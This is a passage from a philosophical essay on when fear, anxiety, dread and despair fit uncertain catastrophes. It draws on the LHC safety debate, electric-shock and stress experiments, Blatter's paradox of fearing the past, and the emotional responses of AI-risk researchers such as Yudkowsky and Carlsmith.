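Kent's reasoning suggests that a society should be at least as unwilling to accept the gamble as to accept 80 certain deaths. That is a good reason to pay for another safety review. But the reasoning is about what to permit, and fear may not depend on expected deaths in the same way, because 80 people will die in the accident, while almost certainly nobody will die in the collider case.

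If fear had to be proportional to expected loss, it would also have to grow without limit as the stakes grew. Kent roughly estimates that destroying the Earth would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. If we count those, a 1 in 100 million chance of destroying it is an expected loss of a billion lives, and the collider should have been more frightening than a war certain to kill half a billion people. This is very hard to believe. The ranking is wrong even if the fitting amount of fear can be more than anyone can feel. On this view, a woman waiting to hear whether she has cancer, with a 10 percent chance of bad news, would be making a mistake if she feared the result more than the collider.

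A related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a tiny probability can outweigh everything else if someone describes a large enough harm. Ord and colleagues discuss a version in which their argument seems to imply that we shouldn't drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the expected losses cancel out. This reply works for decisions but not for fear. A man standing between two equally hungry lions has no reason to run one way rather than the other, but he is still in danger. If any chance of total loss merited strong fear, we should be very afraid whether or not we drop the pencil.

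It is more natural to conclude that higher stakes can lower the probability at which fear becomes fitting, but not to zero. Under a threshold rule, greater badness can then make up for lower probability only up to a point. Unless the fitting amount of anxiety can be too small to notice, this conclusion also counts against the broad reading of the Simple View, on which anxiety fits any bad outcome with a probability above zero. On the narrow reading, anxiety about the LHC was not fitting for a physicist who reasonably believed outright that it was safe.

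The limited range of human emotion supports the same conclusion. Suppose the worst terror a person can feel fits the certain extinction of humanity. Then proportional fear of a 1 in 100 million chance is a hundred-millionth of that terror, and even the square-root rule gives only a ten-thousandth, amounts too small for anyone to feel. Or suppose a mother already feels the worst terror possible when her child is about to fall from a ledge. Adding eight billion strangers to the ledge can't make her more afraid. A standard that people could meet therefore can't require more fear for every additional life. Fitting fear may not be limited by what people can feel, however, and the philosopher Günther Anders thought that some dangers are too large to feel.

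### Fear for oneself and fear for humanity

On the same figures, each person's own chance of dying because of the collider was also 1 in 100 million. Kent notes that an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack is around 2 in 100 million, and most people aren't troubled by that. Someone who was afraid only for herself had no more to fear from the collider than from an equally unlikely accident that would kill only her, because the deaths of others would not have made her own any worse.

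The larger stakes matter only if her fear is for humanity. Kent asks whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, since the number of deaths would be nearly the same. Anyone who says yes must care about something besides those deaths, such as the generations that would never exist. That person could consistently have felt no fear for herself but some concern for humanity. Her concern could reasonably have led her to ask for a second safety review, but not to lie awake.

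### Risk as closeness and risk as normalcy

The collider might also have merited little fear for a reason unrelated to how probable a catastrophe was. In *Risk* (2015), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard defends the modal account, on which risk depends on how easily the bad outcome could happen. In The Philosophers' Magazine, he gives the example of Alex Honnold, who climbed the cliff El Capitan without ropes. Honnold was so skilled that he was unlikely to fall, but one slightly misplaced foot would have killed him.

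Pritchard's main argument compares two bombs. The first will explode if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The second will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in a cup competition beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a full sentence of Polish in her next speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds are the same, about 1 in 14 million, but he thinks the first bomb is far riskier. He says people would wait tensely for the lottery draw but would have no similar cause for alarm about the second bomb.

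Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, put the two cases to 105 people. Most judged the risks equal, though people tended to prefer the second bomb. They may not have believed the stipulated odds. A bookmaker offered Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a similar football result, and three independent events at those odds would happen together about once in 125 billion tries. If people doubted the stipulated odds, their greater alarm about the lottery bomb may be a response to probability after all.

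Ebert and colleagues also object that closeness depends too much on what is actually true. Suppose you are about to drill into an old wall that may contain asbestos. If it does, the risk is as high as it can be, because nothing about the world would have to change for the asbestos to be there. You therefore can't judge that the risk is low unless you already believe there is no asbestos. Pritchard replies, as Mace and O'Sullivan recount in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, that the actual risk can differ from a reasonable assessment of it. This may work better for fear than for decisions about drilling. Two neighbors with the same evidence can have equally warranted fears of asbestos even if only one fear is fitting.

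Ebert and colleagues propose *normalcy* instead. On this account, a risk is low if the outcome would call for a special explanation, given the evidence. The Queen's sentence of Polish would need such an explanation, but a particular set of winning lottery numbers would not. They suggest that there may be more than one legitimate notion of risk, and they don't think normalcy should replace probability.

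Both accounts can explain why it made sense to be calm about the collider. If current physics is right, the laws of nature would have to be different for the LHC to destroy the Earth, so the catastrophe was not close, however bad it would have been. This won't reassure anyone who doubts the physics, because if the physics were wrong in the relevant way, disaster might have been very close. The normalcy account handles this doubt better. A mistake in a long safety paper needs little explanation, but if the Earth were destroyed, one would also have to explain why the black hole failed to evaporate and why others like it had not destroyed the white dwarfs.

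### The same stakes with different evidence

An AI catastrophe could be as bad as a collider catastrophe, but the evidence about it is very different. Powerful AI systems have not been tested billions of times in nature, and no established law of physics rules the danger out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also replies to the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny". Experts' estimates vary widely, but someone who accepts one of the larger ones doesn't have to rely on enormous stakes to make a tiny chance matter.

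Doubt about an argument can also lower the estimated risk. Suppose an argument puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 percent, but it is as likely to be unsound as sound, and the chance would be 1 percent if it were unsound. The overall chance is then 5.5 percent. Allowing for error multiplied the risk by a thousand in the one-in-a-billion report, but here it nearly halves the risk. The result is still large enough for a person to fear for herself. If the catastrophe is human extinction within her lifetime, she faces about a third of the risk of one turn at Russian roulette.

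Closeness and normalcy give less guidance about AI than about the collider. How close a catastrophe is depends on how easily developers could lose control of a very powerful system, and people disagree about that. Software faults are normal enough, and so are companies that overlook them. Human extinction as a result would need more explanation. A critic could say it would need so much that fear is out of place, but would have to argue for this, since AI has nothing comparable to the evidence from white dwarfs.

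Both accounts also imply that a catastrophe that could happen in several ways is exactly as risky as the riskiest of those ways, which is awkward for anyone trying to make AI safer. If there were ten equally close and equally normal routes to an AI catastrophe and engineers closed off nine, the risk on both accounts would not have fallen. Someone who became less afraid as a result would be responding to the lower probability, and it is hard to see why that would be a mistake.

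## Electric shock experiments and how felt fear responds to probability

Terrible Lottery raised the question of how frightened people should be at different odds. Psychologists have studied how frightened people actually are by threatening volunteers with something unpleasant, often an electric shock, and varying its probability. If fear did not depend on the odds, a critic could say that people who dread an AI catastrophe are reacting to the mere thought of it, and would feel much the same if the risk were a thousandth as large.

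### What people would pay to avoid a shock

The best-known experiment measured willingness to pay rather than felt fear. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that might give them a brief, painful but harmless shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other people imagined an experiment that might cost them $20. In each group, some were told that the chance of the bad outcome was 1 percent, and others 99 percent. To avoid losing the $20, the median person would pay $1 at 1 percent and $18 at 99 percent, not far from the expected losses of 20 cents and $19.80. To avoid the shock, the median person would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent, an increase of less than half for a shock 99 times as likely.

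The legal scholar Cass Sunstein relied on this result in *Probability Neglect* (2002) to argue that people in the grip of strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and give far too little weight to how likely it is, though they don't ignore the odds completely. This neglect is different from overestimating the odds, as someone who remembers a recent plane crash may do, because a person can neglect probability by refusing to fly even when they know how rare crashes are.

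Sunstein also ran his own experiment, in which 83 law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description of the cancer was plain, students facing a risk of 1 in 100,000 offered 173 percent more on average than students facing 1 in a million. When the description was gruesome, they offered only 81 percent more. He had predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The increases were also nearly the same in dollars, about $123 and $108. The percentage was lower with the gruesome description mainly because students who read it already offered about $133 on average for the smaller risk, compared with $71 among those who read the plain one.

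Even calm people have trouble with small probabilities. Sunstein cites work by Howard Kunreuther and his coauthors, who found that people would pay about the same premium to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk as a 1 in 10 million risk. In other insurance experiments, people offered little or nothing when the probability of a loss was below some level, and far more than the expected loss when it was above that level. This resembles the threshold rule for fear, but it may only mean that people round small probabilities down to zero.

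### Payments and feelings

Hypothetical payments are a doubtful measure of fear. A person can offer $7 to avoid a shock without feeling afraid, perhaps because she has no idea what avoiding a shock is worth. Sunstein therefore also uses evidence about feelings from *Risk as Feelings*, a 2001 review by Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues. In some of the experiments they reviewed, volunteers waited through a countdown to a possible shock. Their bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference. In another study, the highest prices people said they would pay for risky investments depended on the probabilities of gain and loss, but the worry they reported hardly did.

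The investment study is especially useful because it measured both the prices investors set and how worried they were. The investors took the odds into account when they set a price, but their worry stayed about the same. So a person can act sensibly on a probability that does not affect her feelings, and we may learn little about how afraid people are from experiments on what they choose or pay.

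### Replications with kisses, real shocks and side effects

Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested a pleasant outcome by asking 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When people were certain to get their choice, 35 percent preferred the kiss, but when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 51 percent preferring the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely. Their result counts against the general theory that emotion makes people insensitive to odds, but they did not repeat the shock experiment, so the theory may or may not hold for pain.

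Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, used real pain. Their 37 volunteers lay in a brain scanner with electrodes on one foot and, after 120 rounds in which they learned what the shocks felt like, made 60 choices between a stronger shock that was less likely and a weaker one that was more likely. Berns and colleagues then fitted a standard formula for how people distort probabilities:

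w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it gets in the person's choices. If γ is 1, there is no distortion, and the further γ falls below 1, the less the weight changes over the middle of the range. The median volunteer had a γ of about 0.69, almost exactly what earlier studies had found for imaginary losses of money. With that value, a 1 in 6 chance of a shock counts as about 23 percent and a 5 in 6 chance as about 70 percent. The more likely shock therefore gets about three times the weight of the less likely one, instead of five times, which is a much smaller distortion than the $7 and $10 figures imply.

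Experiments on drug side effects support Sunstein better. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked students what they would pay to avoid side effects such as insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different chances of different side effects, and between pairs of gambles in which each side effect was replaced by the sum of money they had named. In the last of three studies, with 96 students, 76 percent chose between drugs in a way that fitted a simple rule, which is to ignore probability and pick the option whose worst outcome is less bad. Only 21 percent fitted that rule when the outcomes were losses of money.

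McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) suggest in *Valuing Money and Things* that emotion may not be responsible for such gaps, because people can easily take 10 percent of $20 but don't know how to take 10 percent of insomnia. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested this with 82 students, half of whom saw their own price for the side effect printed beside it. The gap did not shrink, which counts against the suggestion.

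It is still doubtful that these students ignored the odds. In the study with 96 students, they had to click a box to see each number, and even those whose choices fitted the rule opened the probability boxes more than four times per choice. A formula that distorts probabilities, like the one above, explained the side-effect choices about as well as the rule did. And the students rated how upset the side effects would make them, not how afraid they were.

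Differences in experience may explain the conflicting results. The volunteers in the scanner had felt the shocks many times before they chose, while the people who offered $7 and the students who chose between drugs were imagining something that would not happen to them. If this is right, it poses a problem for fear of AI, because nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

### Spending coins to avoid a noise

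Notebaert, Masschelein and colleagues, in *To risk or not to risk*, studied how people protect themselves when likelihood and severity vary separately. Seventy-six students, about half of them anxious by temperament, faced repeated bursts of noise through headphones. The noise ranged from 60 to 100 decibels, and its likelihood from 20 to 100 percent. The shades of two colored rectangles showed these levels, so that students couldn't simply multiply the numbers. A student could cancel the noise by spending a virtual coin but then had no coin for the next two rounds, so it made sense to save it for the worst threats.

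The students did this fairly well. Around the middle of the range, a 20-point rise in likelihood nearly doubled the odds that a student would spend the coin, and a 10-decibel rise in volume nearly tripled them. Likelihood also mattered more when the noise was louder, as expected if people combine the two. The anxious students combined them slightly better than the others, though this small advantage became uncertain once Notebaert and colleagues adjusted for age and gender. In this task, at least, the anxious students were no worse at telling large risks from small ones.

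This is good evidence that people facing a threat can use probabilities. It is weaker evidence about fear, because the experiment recorded what students did with their coins, not how they felt. Like the investors, they may have been about as nervous at 20 percent as at 80. The likelihood also never fell below 20 percent, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a risk of 1 in 1,000.

On some rounds, a scrambled rectangle hid either the volume or the likelihood. The average volume was 80 decibels, but students spent their coins as if an unknown volume were about 65. They also seem to have treated an unknown likelihood as somewhat below average, though the evidence for this is less clear. The students thus took fewer precautions when facing an unknown, although people often assume that the unknown frightens us into taking too many.

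### Stress and unpredictable shocks

*Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring anxiety itself. On each of 320 trials, 45 volunteers saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Whenever there was a snake, they got a painful shock to the hand. A correct guess earned five pence but did not prevent the shock. The chance of a snake under each rock changed without warning every 26 to 38 trials, so the volunteers had to keep learning the odds.

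De Berker and colleagues used each volunteer's guesses to estimate what that person believed about the odds at each moment. They compared these estimates with each volunteer's 65 stress ratings and, for some volunteers, with pupil size and finger sweat. All three measures rose with uncertainty. They calculated uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the believed chance of a shock, so it is 0.25 when the chance is 50 percent and 0.09 when it is 10 or 90 percent. Recent shocks also raised stress. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, a newer experiment, found stronger stress responses to an uncertain drop than to cold water, but those threats differ in more than their uncertainty.

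The experiment is strong evidence that unpredictability is stressful in itself, but weaker evidence about how people feel when they face a single, very likely harm. Whenever one rock had a 90 percent chance of hiding a snake, and so of delivering a shock, the other had a 10 percent chance. If the two rocks appeared equally often, people could expect about as many shocks in that stretch of the experiment as in a stretch where both rocks were at 50 percent, but they could better predict when the shocks would come. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that people would be calmer about a 90 percent chance of a shock than about a 50 percent chance.

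### Fear as evidence of risk

Although the results conflict, felt fear seems to follow probability loosely at best, so the strength of a person's fear is poor evidence of the size of a risk. Suppose that 70 percent of people would be very afraid of a 1 percent chance of a shock, and 80 percent would be very afraid of a 99 percent chance. If a woman is equally likely to be facing either, learning that she is very afraid should raise your confidence that she faces the larger risk only from 50 to 53 percent. Similarly, a person's terror or calm about AI is weak evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

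But this doesn't show that the woman's fear is unfitting. If she does face the 99 percent chance, her fear matches the danger, even if she would have been nearly as afraid at 1 percent. Similarly, a juror who would have convicted anybody is still correct when he convicts a guilty man, though we would trust his next verdict less.

If a greater probability merits much more fear, insensitivity to probability shows that some of people's fears are the wrong size, but not which ones. Someone who pays $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock should, by proportion, pay $693 to avoid a 99 percent chance. Someone who pays $10 at 99 percent should pay about 10 cents at 1 percent. We can guess that $7 is too much, because hardly anyone would pay $693 to avoid a brief, harmless shock. We can't check fear of AI this way. If a man who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent is as frightened as a man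 who puts it at 50 percent, the first may be too afraid, or the second may not be afraid enough.

Sunstein allows that when nobody can assign a probability, people may do well to focus on the worst case. This weakens the charge of probability neglect against someone who fears AI and has no idea of the odds, since there is no known figure for her to neglect. But his exception is about which precautions to choose, not how afraid to be. It also doesn't help someone who has an estimate and whose fear would stay the same if that estimate fell by a factor of a hundred.

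### Whether stress at even odds is a mistake

If Kurth is right that anxiety presents its object as uncertain, one would expect stress that is anxiety to peak where the outcome is least predictable. Stress that responds to how much harm to expect shouldn't peak there. The formula p(1 − p) also gave the uncertainty rule for Ana, Ben and Carla, so the volunteers' stress rose and fell roughly as fitting anxiety should under that rule.

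De Berker and colleagues think the stress was also adaptive, because volunteers whose stress followed uncertainty more closely guessed better. The correlation was moderate for stress ratings (0.37) and stronger for pupil size (0.62). This doesn't prove that the stress helped, since a better understanding of the odds may have improved both the volunteers' guesses and the accuracy of their feelings. Even if the stress did help, being useful wouldn't make it fitting.

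A harder problem is that the volunteers' stress followed uncertainty that nobody could remove. De Berker and colleagues distinguish not knowing how a fair coin will land from not knowing whether the coin is fair. More tosses can show whether it is fair, but not how it will land next. Stress matched the first kind best. On the Simple View this is no mistake, because a painful shock is bad and its arrival was uncertain. But Kurth's later condition requires a reason to investigate the threat and reduce one's exposure to it. The volunteers had some reason to keep watching, because the odds might change and correct guesses earned money, but nothing they learned could spare them a shock. By that stricter standard, much of their anxiety may not have been fitting.

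The uncertainty rule is believable only if dread replaces anxiety as a harm becomes nearly certain. The experiment also can't show whether this happens, because neither asking people how stressed they feel nor measuring their pupils would distinguish dread from anxiety.

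## An interrupted phone call and fear of what may already be settled

The volunteers in the shock experiments were waiting for something that had not happened yet. People also fear things that have already either happened or not, such as having left the stove on, and Blatter builds a paradox from such fears. Imagine that you have put a lot of money into one stock. You are out with a nearly dead phone when your broker calls, sounding unsettled. She says the stock market has just crashed, and then your battery dies. You panic because you may have lost everything.

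Your fear seems warranted. But you know the money is already either gone or safe. If it is gone, sadness would fit better than fear, and if it is safe, the crash doesn't threaten it. So you seem to know that your fear doesn't fit, which makes it hard to see how your evidence could support it.

### Four premises that conflict

Blatter traces the paradox to four premises, each of which looks harmless:

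1. Fear fits only what is dangerous.
2. Fear is warranted only if the person is justified in thinking that it fits.
3. Some fears about the past are warranted, including yours about the money.
4. Danger is a probability of harm to something valued, and the probability is above zero and below one.

The trouble comes from the word "probability" in the last premise. It could mean *credence*, how confident a person actually is that harm has happened or will happen. Your fear about the money would then fit, but so would nearly everyone else's. A hiker convinced that a harmless animal on the path will attack him has a high credence in being harmed, so his fear would fit. For his fear to be warranted, he would only need good reason to think that he *has* this credence, and he could get that by introspection, without looking at the animal.

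Perhaps whether fear is fitting depends on *rational* credence, the confidence that a person's evidence supports. The hiker's fear would then be unfitting if his evidence didn't support it. But the swimmer's fear of the replica shark would be fitting, because his evidence does support it. Fittingness and warrant would be the same thing, and an onlooker who knew about the replica could no longer say that the swimmer's fear was warranted but unfitting.

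The remaining possibility is *objective chance*, a tendency in the situation itself. This gives the right answer about the replica, but it produces the paradox. Once you have either lost your money in the market or kept it, the chance that you have lost it is one or zero. You know this, so you can't be justified in thinking there is any danger, and by the second premise your fear isn't warranted.

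Blatter tests the reply that the chance is still whatever it was just before the event. He imagines a mother who was about equally likely to catch either of two planes, the later of which crashed. On this view, the chance that she was on the later plane is still 50 percent even after she phones to say that she caught the earlier one. Fear for her would then still be fitting, and so would fear about every other disaster that might have happened but didn't.

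It doesn't help to say that either credence or chance is enough for danger, because the hiker's credence would then make his fear fitting again.

### Three ways out

One way out is to deny that your fear about the money is warranted. Blatter thinks this would mean rejecting too many other fears. In a world where earlier events determined everything that followed, the chance of any future harm would also be one or zero. People who knew they lived in such a world could never be warranted in fearing anything, even a roaring bear in front of them. Blatter leaves this response open to anyone willing to give up many ordinary judgments.

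A milder version is that your feeling is warranted but is anxiety, not fear. *Fear of the Past* (Bordini and Torrengo 2022) attributes something like this to the philosopher Wayne Davis. This version fits the Simple View well, since your evidence leaves the loss unsettled whatever has happened to the money. So the paradox is mainly a problem for fear in the strict sense.

Bordini and Torrengo themselves think that people can genuinely fear the past, and they offer a different account of danger. They distinguish the time of a dangerous thing from the time of the harm it may cause. When a boy meets a bully in a school corridor, the bully is there now but the harm would come later. On their view, a danger is the source of a probability of harm, and that source can lie in the past. The crash is over, but it can still be dangerous to you because you may yet find that you can't pay your bills.

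This works well for money, but less well when the worst harm would also be in the past. Bordini and Torrengo discuss Sarah, who learns that a plane crashed two hours ago and fears that her mother was on it. They say that part of what she fears lies ahead, such as a life without her mother. Blatter finds this rather self-centered, since the obvious harm is the one to her mother. Bordini and Torrengo also suggest that Sarah may imagine the crash so vividly that it seems still to come. That may explain why she is terrified, but it can't show that her terror is fitting, because the crash has already happened.

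Bordini and Torrengo treat some cases as borderline. In one, a parent at work on Monday afternoon realizes that her daughter, who skates badly, may have gone to the ice rink alone that morning. The rink has closed, so any injury has already happened, and they expect the parent's fear to be real but somewhat faint. This is doubtful, because until the parent reaches her daughter by phone, she may be as frightened as if she were watching the girl step onto the ice.

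Blatter himself gives up the second premise. On his definition, fear is warranted if the evidence supports a credence in harm that is neither negligible nor certain. This doesn't mention fittingness, so he can define fittingness in terms of warrant. Fear fits if it would still be warranted for someone in the same situation who had ideal information. With ideal information, you would know whether the money was gone, and you would feel grief or relief. Your fear is therefore warranted but unfitting. This is not a contradiction, because knowing that a better-informed person would not be afraid doesn't give you that person's information.

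The result depends on what counts as ideal information. If it is only what you could reasonably find out, some fears about the past may fit. If it includes every relevant fact that exists anywhere at the time, your fear that the money is gone doesn't fit. If it also includes facts about the future, no fear fits, since an ideally informed person would know how everything turns out. Blatter doesn't choose a standard, though he thinks a moderate one would be enough.

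His solution oddly implies that the fear that the money is gone is equally unfitting whether it is gone or not, although most people would say that an investor who had lost everything was right to be afraid. Bordini and Torrengo can explain this judgment, since only the ruined investor has unpaid bills ahead of her. The two proposals are compatible. Even someone who knew exactly what the crash had done might not know what would follow from it.

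### Facts already fixed and choices not yet made

Some of the uncertainty about AI resembles the uncertainty about the money. The question of whether a given training method would make a very powerful system safe may already have an answer, even if nobody has found it. Other questions have no answer yet because they depend on what people decide. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil that touched on both kinds. They discussed how well future AI systems will treat people, how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice, and the possible need for a global treaty, which governments may or may not sign.

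The division isn't perfectly clean. How hard it is to make AI safe depends partly on which systems companies build and how long they take over it. But suppose, for simplicity, that the problem is already either hard or easy. Nora has a 30 percent credence that it is hard. She thinks that if it is hard there is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, because people may still choose well, and that if it is easy the chance is close to zero. Her overall credence in catastrophe is

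0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

or 12 percent. Yet the chance of catastrophe is not 12 percent in either case. It is 40 percent or nearly zero, and Nora knows this.

If fit depends on the actual danger, Nora should feel either the fear suited to a 40 percent chance or almost no fear. She can then be sure that a fear suited to 12 percent is the wrong size, although she can't tell whether it is too weak or too strong. But her evidence doesn't support either of the other two levels of fear. Fear suited to 40 percent, for example, would treat the problem as certainly hard when she thinks it is probably easy. On Blatter's definition of warrant, her fear should match the 12 percent.

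Nora's case also supports that definition. She ought to think it 70 percent likely that there is almost no danger, so she isn't justified in thinking that fear fits, and by the second premise no fear of AI would be warranted for her. By the same reasoning, a swimmer who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the shark beside him was real should be perfectly calm, which is very hard to believe. The second premise therefore gives implausible results even when the harm lies entirely in the future.

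It is less clear that the 12 percent alone determines how afraid Nora should be. Under the proportional rule, the fear that fits a plain 12 percent risk equals the average of the two fears that might fit, weighted by her credences. Under the square-root rule, it is nearly twice as strong as that average. Under a threshold of 15 percent, a plain 12 percent risk merits no fear, but Nora thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she faces a danger well above the threshold. Someone who thinks she should be afraid anyway must either lower the threshold or let her fear depend on the possibilities that make up her 12 percent.

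The distinction also affects what counts as good news. If researchers proved that the problem was easy, Nora's estimate would fall almost to zero, but she would have learned only that there had been little danger all along. If governments signed a treaty that halved the chance of catastrophe in the hard case, her estimate would fall only to 6 percent, but the treaty would have made the world safer if the problem was hard.

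Blatter says that fear about the past gives people a strong urge to find out what happened, because they can no longer affect it, while fear about the future makes them want to protect themselves. Nora has reason to do both. Her fear meets Kurth's later condition for fitting anxiety more easily than the volunteers' stress did, at least if she can do either.

### When doom seems nearly certain

Nora's credence is far from both zero and one. Some people put theirs close to one, where dread or despair may begin to fit better than fear. Taken literally, Blatter's definition of danger still allows fear at 99 percent, but a harm with that probability could count as practically certain.

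The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On April 1, 2022, he published a post announcing MIRI's new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The date and the title were partly a joke, but Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reads most of the post as serious. In his summary, Yudkowsky thinks humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible strategy for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky also thinks people should still try to raise the log odds of survival, and that thinking of this as dying with dignity will help them.

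The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds counts the same, so going from a 0.1 percent chance to 0.2 percent counts about as much as going from 50 percent to 67 percent. People who expect to fail can measure their progress this way without pretending they will probably succeed.

Yudkowsky also advised readers not to attach their emotions to survival, because they probably wouldn't survive. His concern, as Ladish understands it, was that people who need to believe in a way out will stop facing the facts. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* gives another reason for his approach. People who see no decent chance of success often do nothing. They may lie in bed, paralyzed by depression, or spend a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. These may be good reasons not to hope for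 survival, but they are the wrong kind of reason to show that hope is unfitting.

Much of Ladish's reply is also about motivation. He finds the phrase depressing because it reminds him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and he says that hope helps him get up in the morning. He prefers the example of a losing player in the card game *Magic: The Gathering* who works out which cards could still save her and plays as if she might draw one. Some commenters objected that a card player can know all of these cards, but nobody knows every way humanity might survive. They added that someone who bets everything on one way could ruin the others.

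Ladish seems to be right that hope is compatible with long odds, and his claim does bear on fit. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin can merit anxiety, a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival should leave something to hope for. To despair is to treat survival as out of reach, so despair doesn't fit while survival is a real possibility. But the collider example suggests that a chance of disaster can be too small to merit fear, and a chance of rescue might likewise be too small to merit hope.

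Grief is harder to justify than despair. Blatter says that something counts as a loss only once it is certain, so even at a 99 percent probability of catastrophe it would be too early to grieve for humanity. People do grieve for a dying parent before the death, but some of that grief may be for things already gone, such as the parent's old strength or the years the family had expected to have together. Someone convinced that AI will end the world could grieve in the same way for a future she had counted on. She might add that nobody will be left to grieve afterwards, which is a moving reason to want to grieve now but doesn't mean that humanity has already been lost.

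Dread seems to best fit a future harm that is nearly certain, and it can exist alongside fear. A prisoner who knows he will be executed in the morning may dread his death and fear that it will hurt, because only the pain is in doubt. In her speech *For Every Ailment*, Gretta, a former therapist who works at MIRI, describes how hard it is to face the possible end of humanity without crumpling, panicking or looking away.

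None of these emotions is warranted unless the evidence supports near certainty, and many informed people deny that it does. The problem of the phone call also arises when someone is nearly certain. Suppose a man is 95 percent confident that it is already too late to prevent a catastrophe. His despair is fitting if he is right but not if he is wrong, in which case people may still be able to save what he despairs of.

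Yudkowsky's later account of his own feelings, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), is calmer than one might expect. He writes that when journalists ask how he is coping with the end of the world, he tells them he dislikes drama and remembers that "it's not about me". He refuses to play the familiar character whom approaching doom drives mad, and says he simply decided to stay sane. He doubts that his methods will work for many others. In a comment, Kaj Sotala objected that the difficulty is not only to avoid doing crazy things, and that people whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a world that will outlast them may no longer know what a sane response would be.

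Yudkowsky's advice is mostly about how to behave, and it is consistent with thinking that the situation is dreadful. He says he hasn't tried to become indifferent to bad things. He may be right that it is self-absorbed to make the end of the world a story about one's own distress, but inferring from this that great distress would be unfitting would commit the moralistic fallacy.

His recent writing doesn't treat the outcome as settled, either. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, celebrate "still being alive and fighting" and ask for everyone's help. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, had already reported that MIRI was more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. Someone who shares that outlook might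 fittingly despair of a technical solution and still fear what governments will decide, because they haven't decided yet.

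## An AI risk researcher who believed in the danger without feeling it

Some people think an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility but feel no despair, dread or even fear about it. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith describes being one of them. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then studying the dangers of AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. When someone first mentioned the risk to him in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read more and decided the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but it still didn't frighten him.

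The researcher pictured burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, and hazmat suits and body bags when he thought about biological risks, but almost nothing when he thought about AI. Late one night in an office kitchen, he asked someone how to imagine AI killing everyone, and they answered "whirling knives". Like him, many people he met in the field accepted the argument but expected at a gut level that life would go on as normal.

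This began to change when he tried the new language models. He had expected them to improve quickly, so they should not have surprised him much, but part of him was surprised, and he felt more worried.

### Whether missing fear is evidence of safety

Carlsmith at first took his lack of fear as a reason to doubt the argument. Gut feelings can reflect things a person has noticed but can't put into words, and they can protect people from clever arguments for false conclusions. If a man says a bridge is about to collapse and then strolls across it, we may wonder whether he believes what he said.

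Carlsmith still thinks gut feelings can be informative, but he now trusts his own less about AI, partly because people are bad at feeling the reality of things they haven't yet experienced. A young man may go to war knowing that he will probably see friends die, and still be unprepared for it. Carlsmith quotes Katja Grace, who also works on AI risk, as saying that the Second World War was abstract in 1935 only in the sense that it hadn't happened yet. A woman who has always known she will die may be shaken when a doctor shows her the scans, but her earlier calm wasn't evidence that she wouldn't die.

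He also noticed that he was reacting to things he had already expected. He had used Siri, but he had never really imagined talking to a smarter machine until one answered him in a human-sounding voice. In 2023 he read about 25 AI agents that lived in a simulated town and organized a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to think he was living in a simulation himself. Yet a year earlier he would have said someone was very likely to build such a thing.

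The shock experiments suggested that how frightened a person feels is weak evidence of how large a risk is. Calm is especially weak evidence when hardly anyone can picture the danger, because most people would feel nothing about it whether or not it was real.

But the same reasoning limits what Carlsmith's later worry shows. If a human-sounding voice can alarm him about systems he already expected, some of his alarm is a response to how vivid they have become. He replies that his future self will have seen more, and that some things have to be experienced to be understood. A soldier, for example, knows what a casualty is in a way that a journalist with the correct count does not. The soldier's experience is a good reason to trust him about how bad war is, but a weaker reason to trust him about how likely the next war is. Carlsmith accepts that a woman with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise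 her current estimate of the risk of a crash just because she knows she will be terrified on the plane.

### How much more worried a person can expect to become

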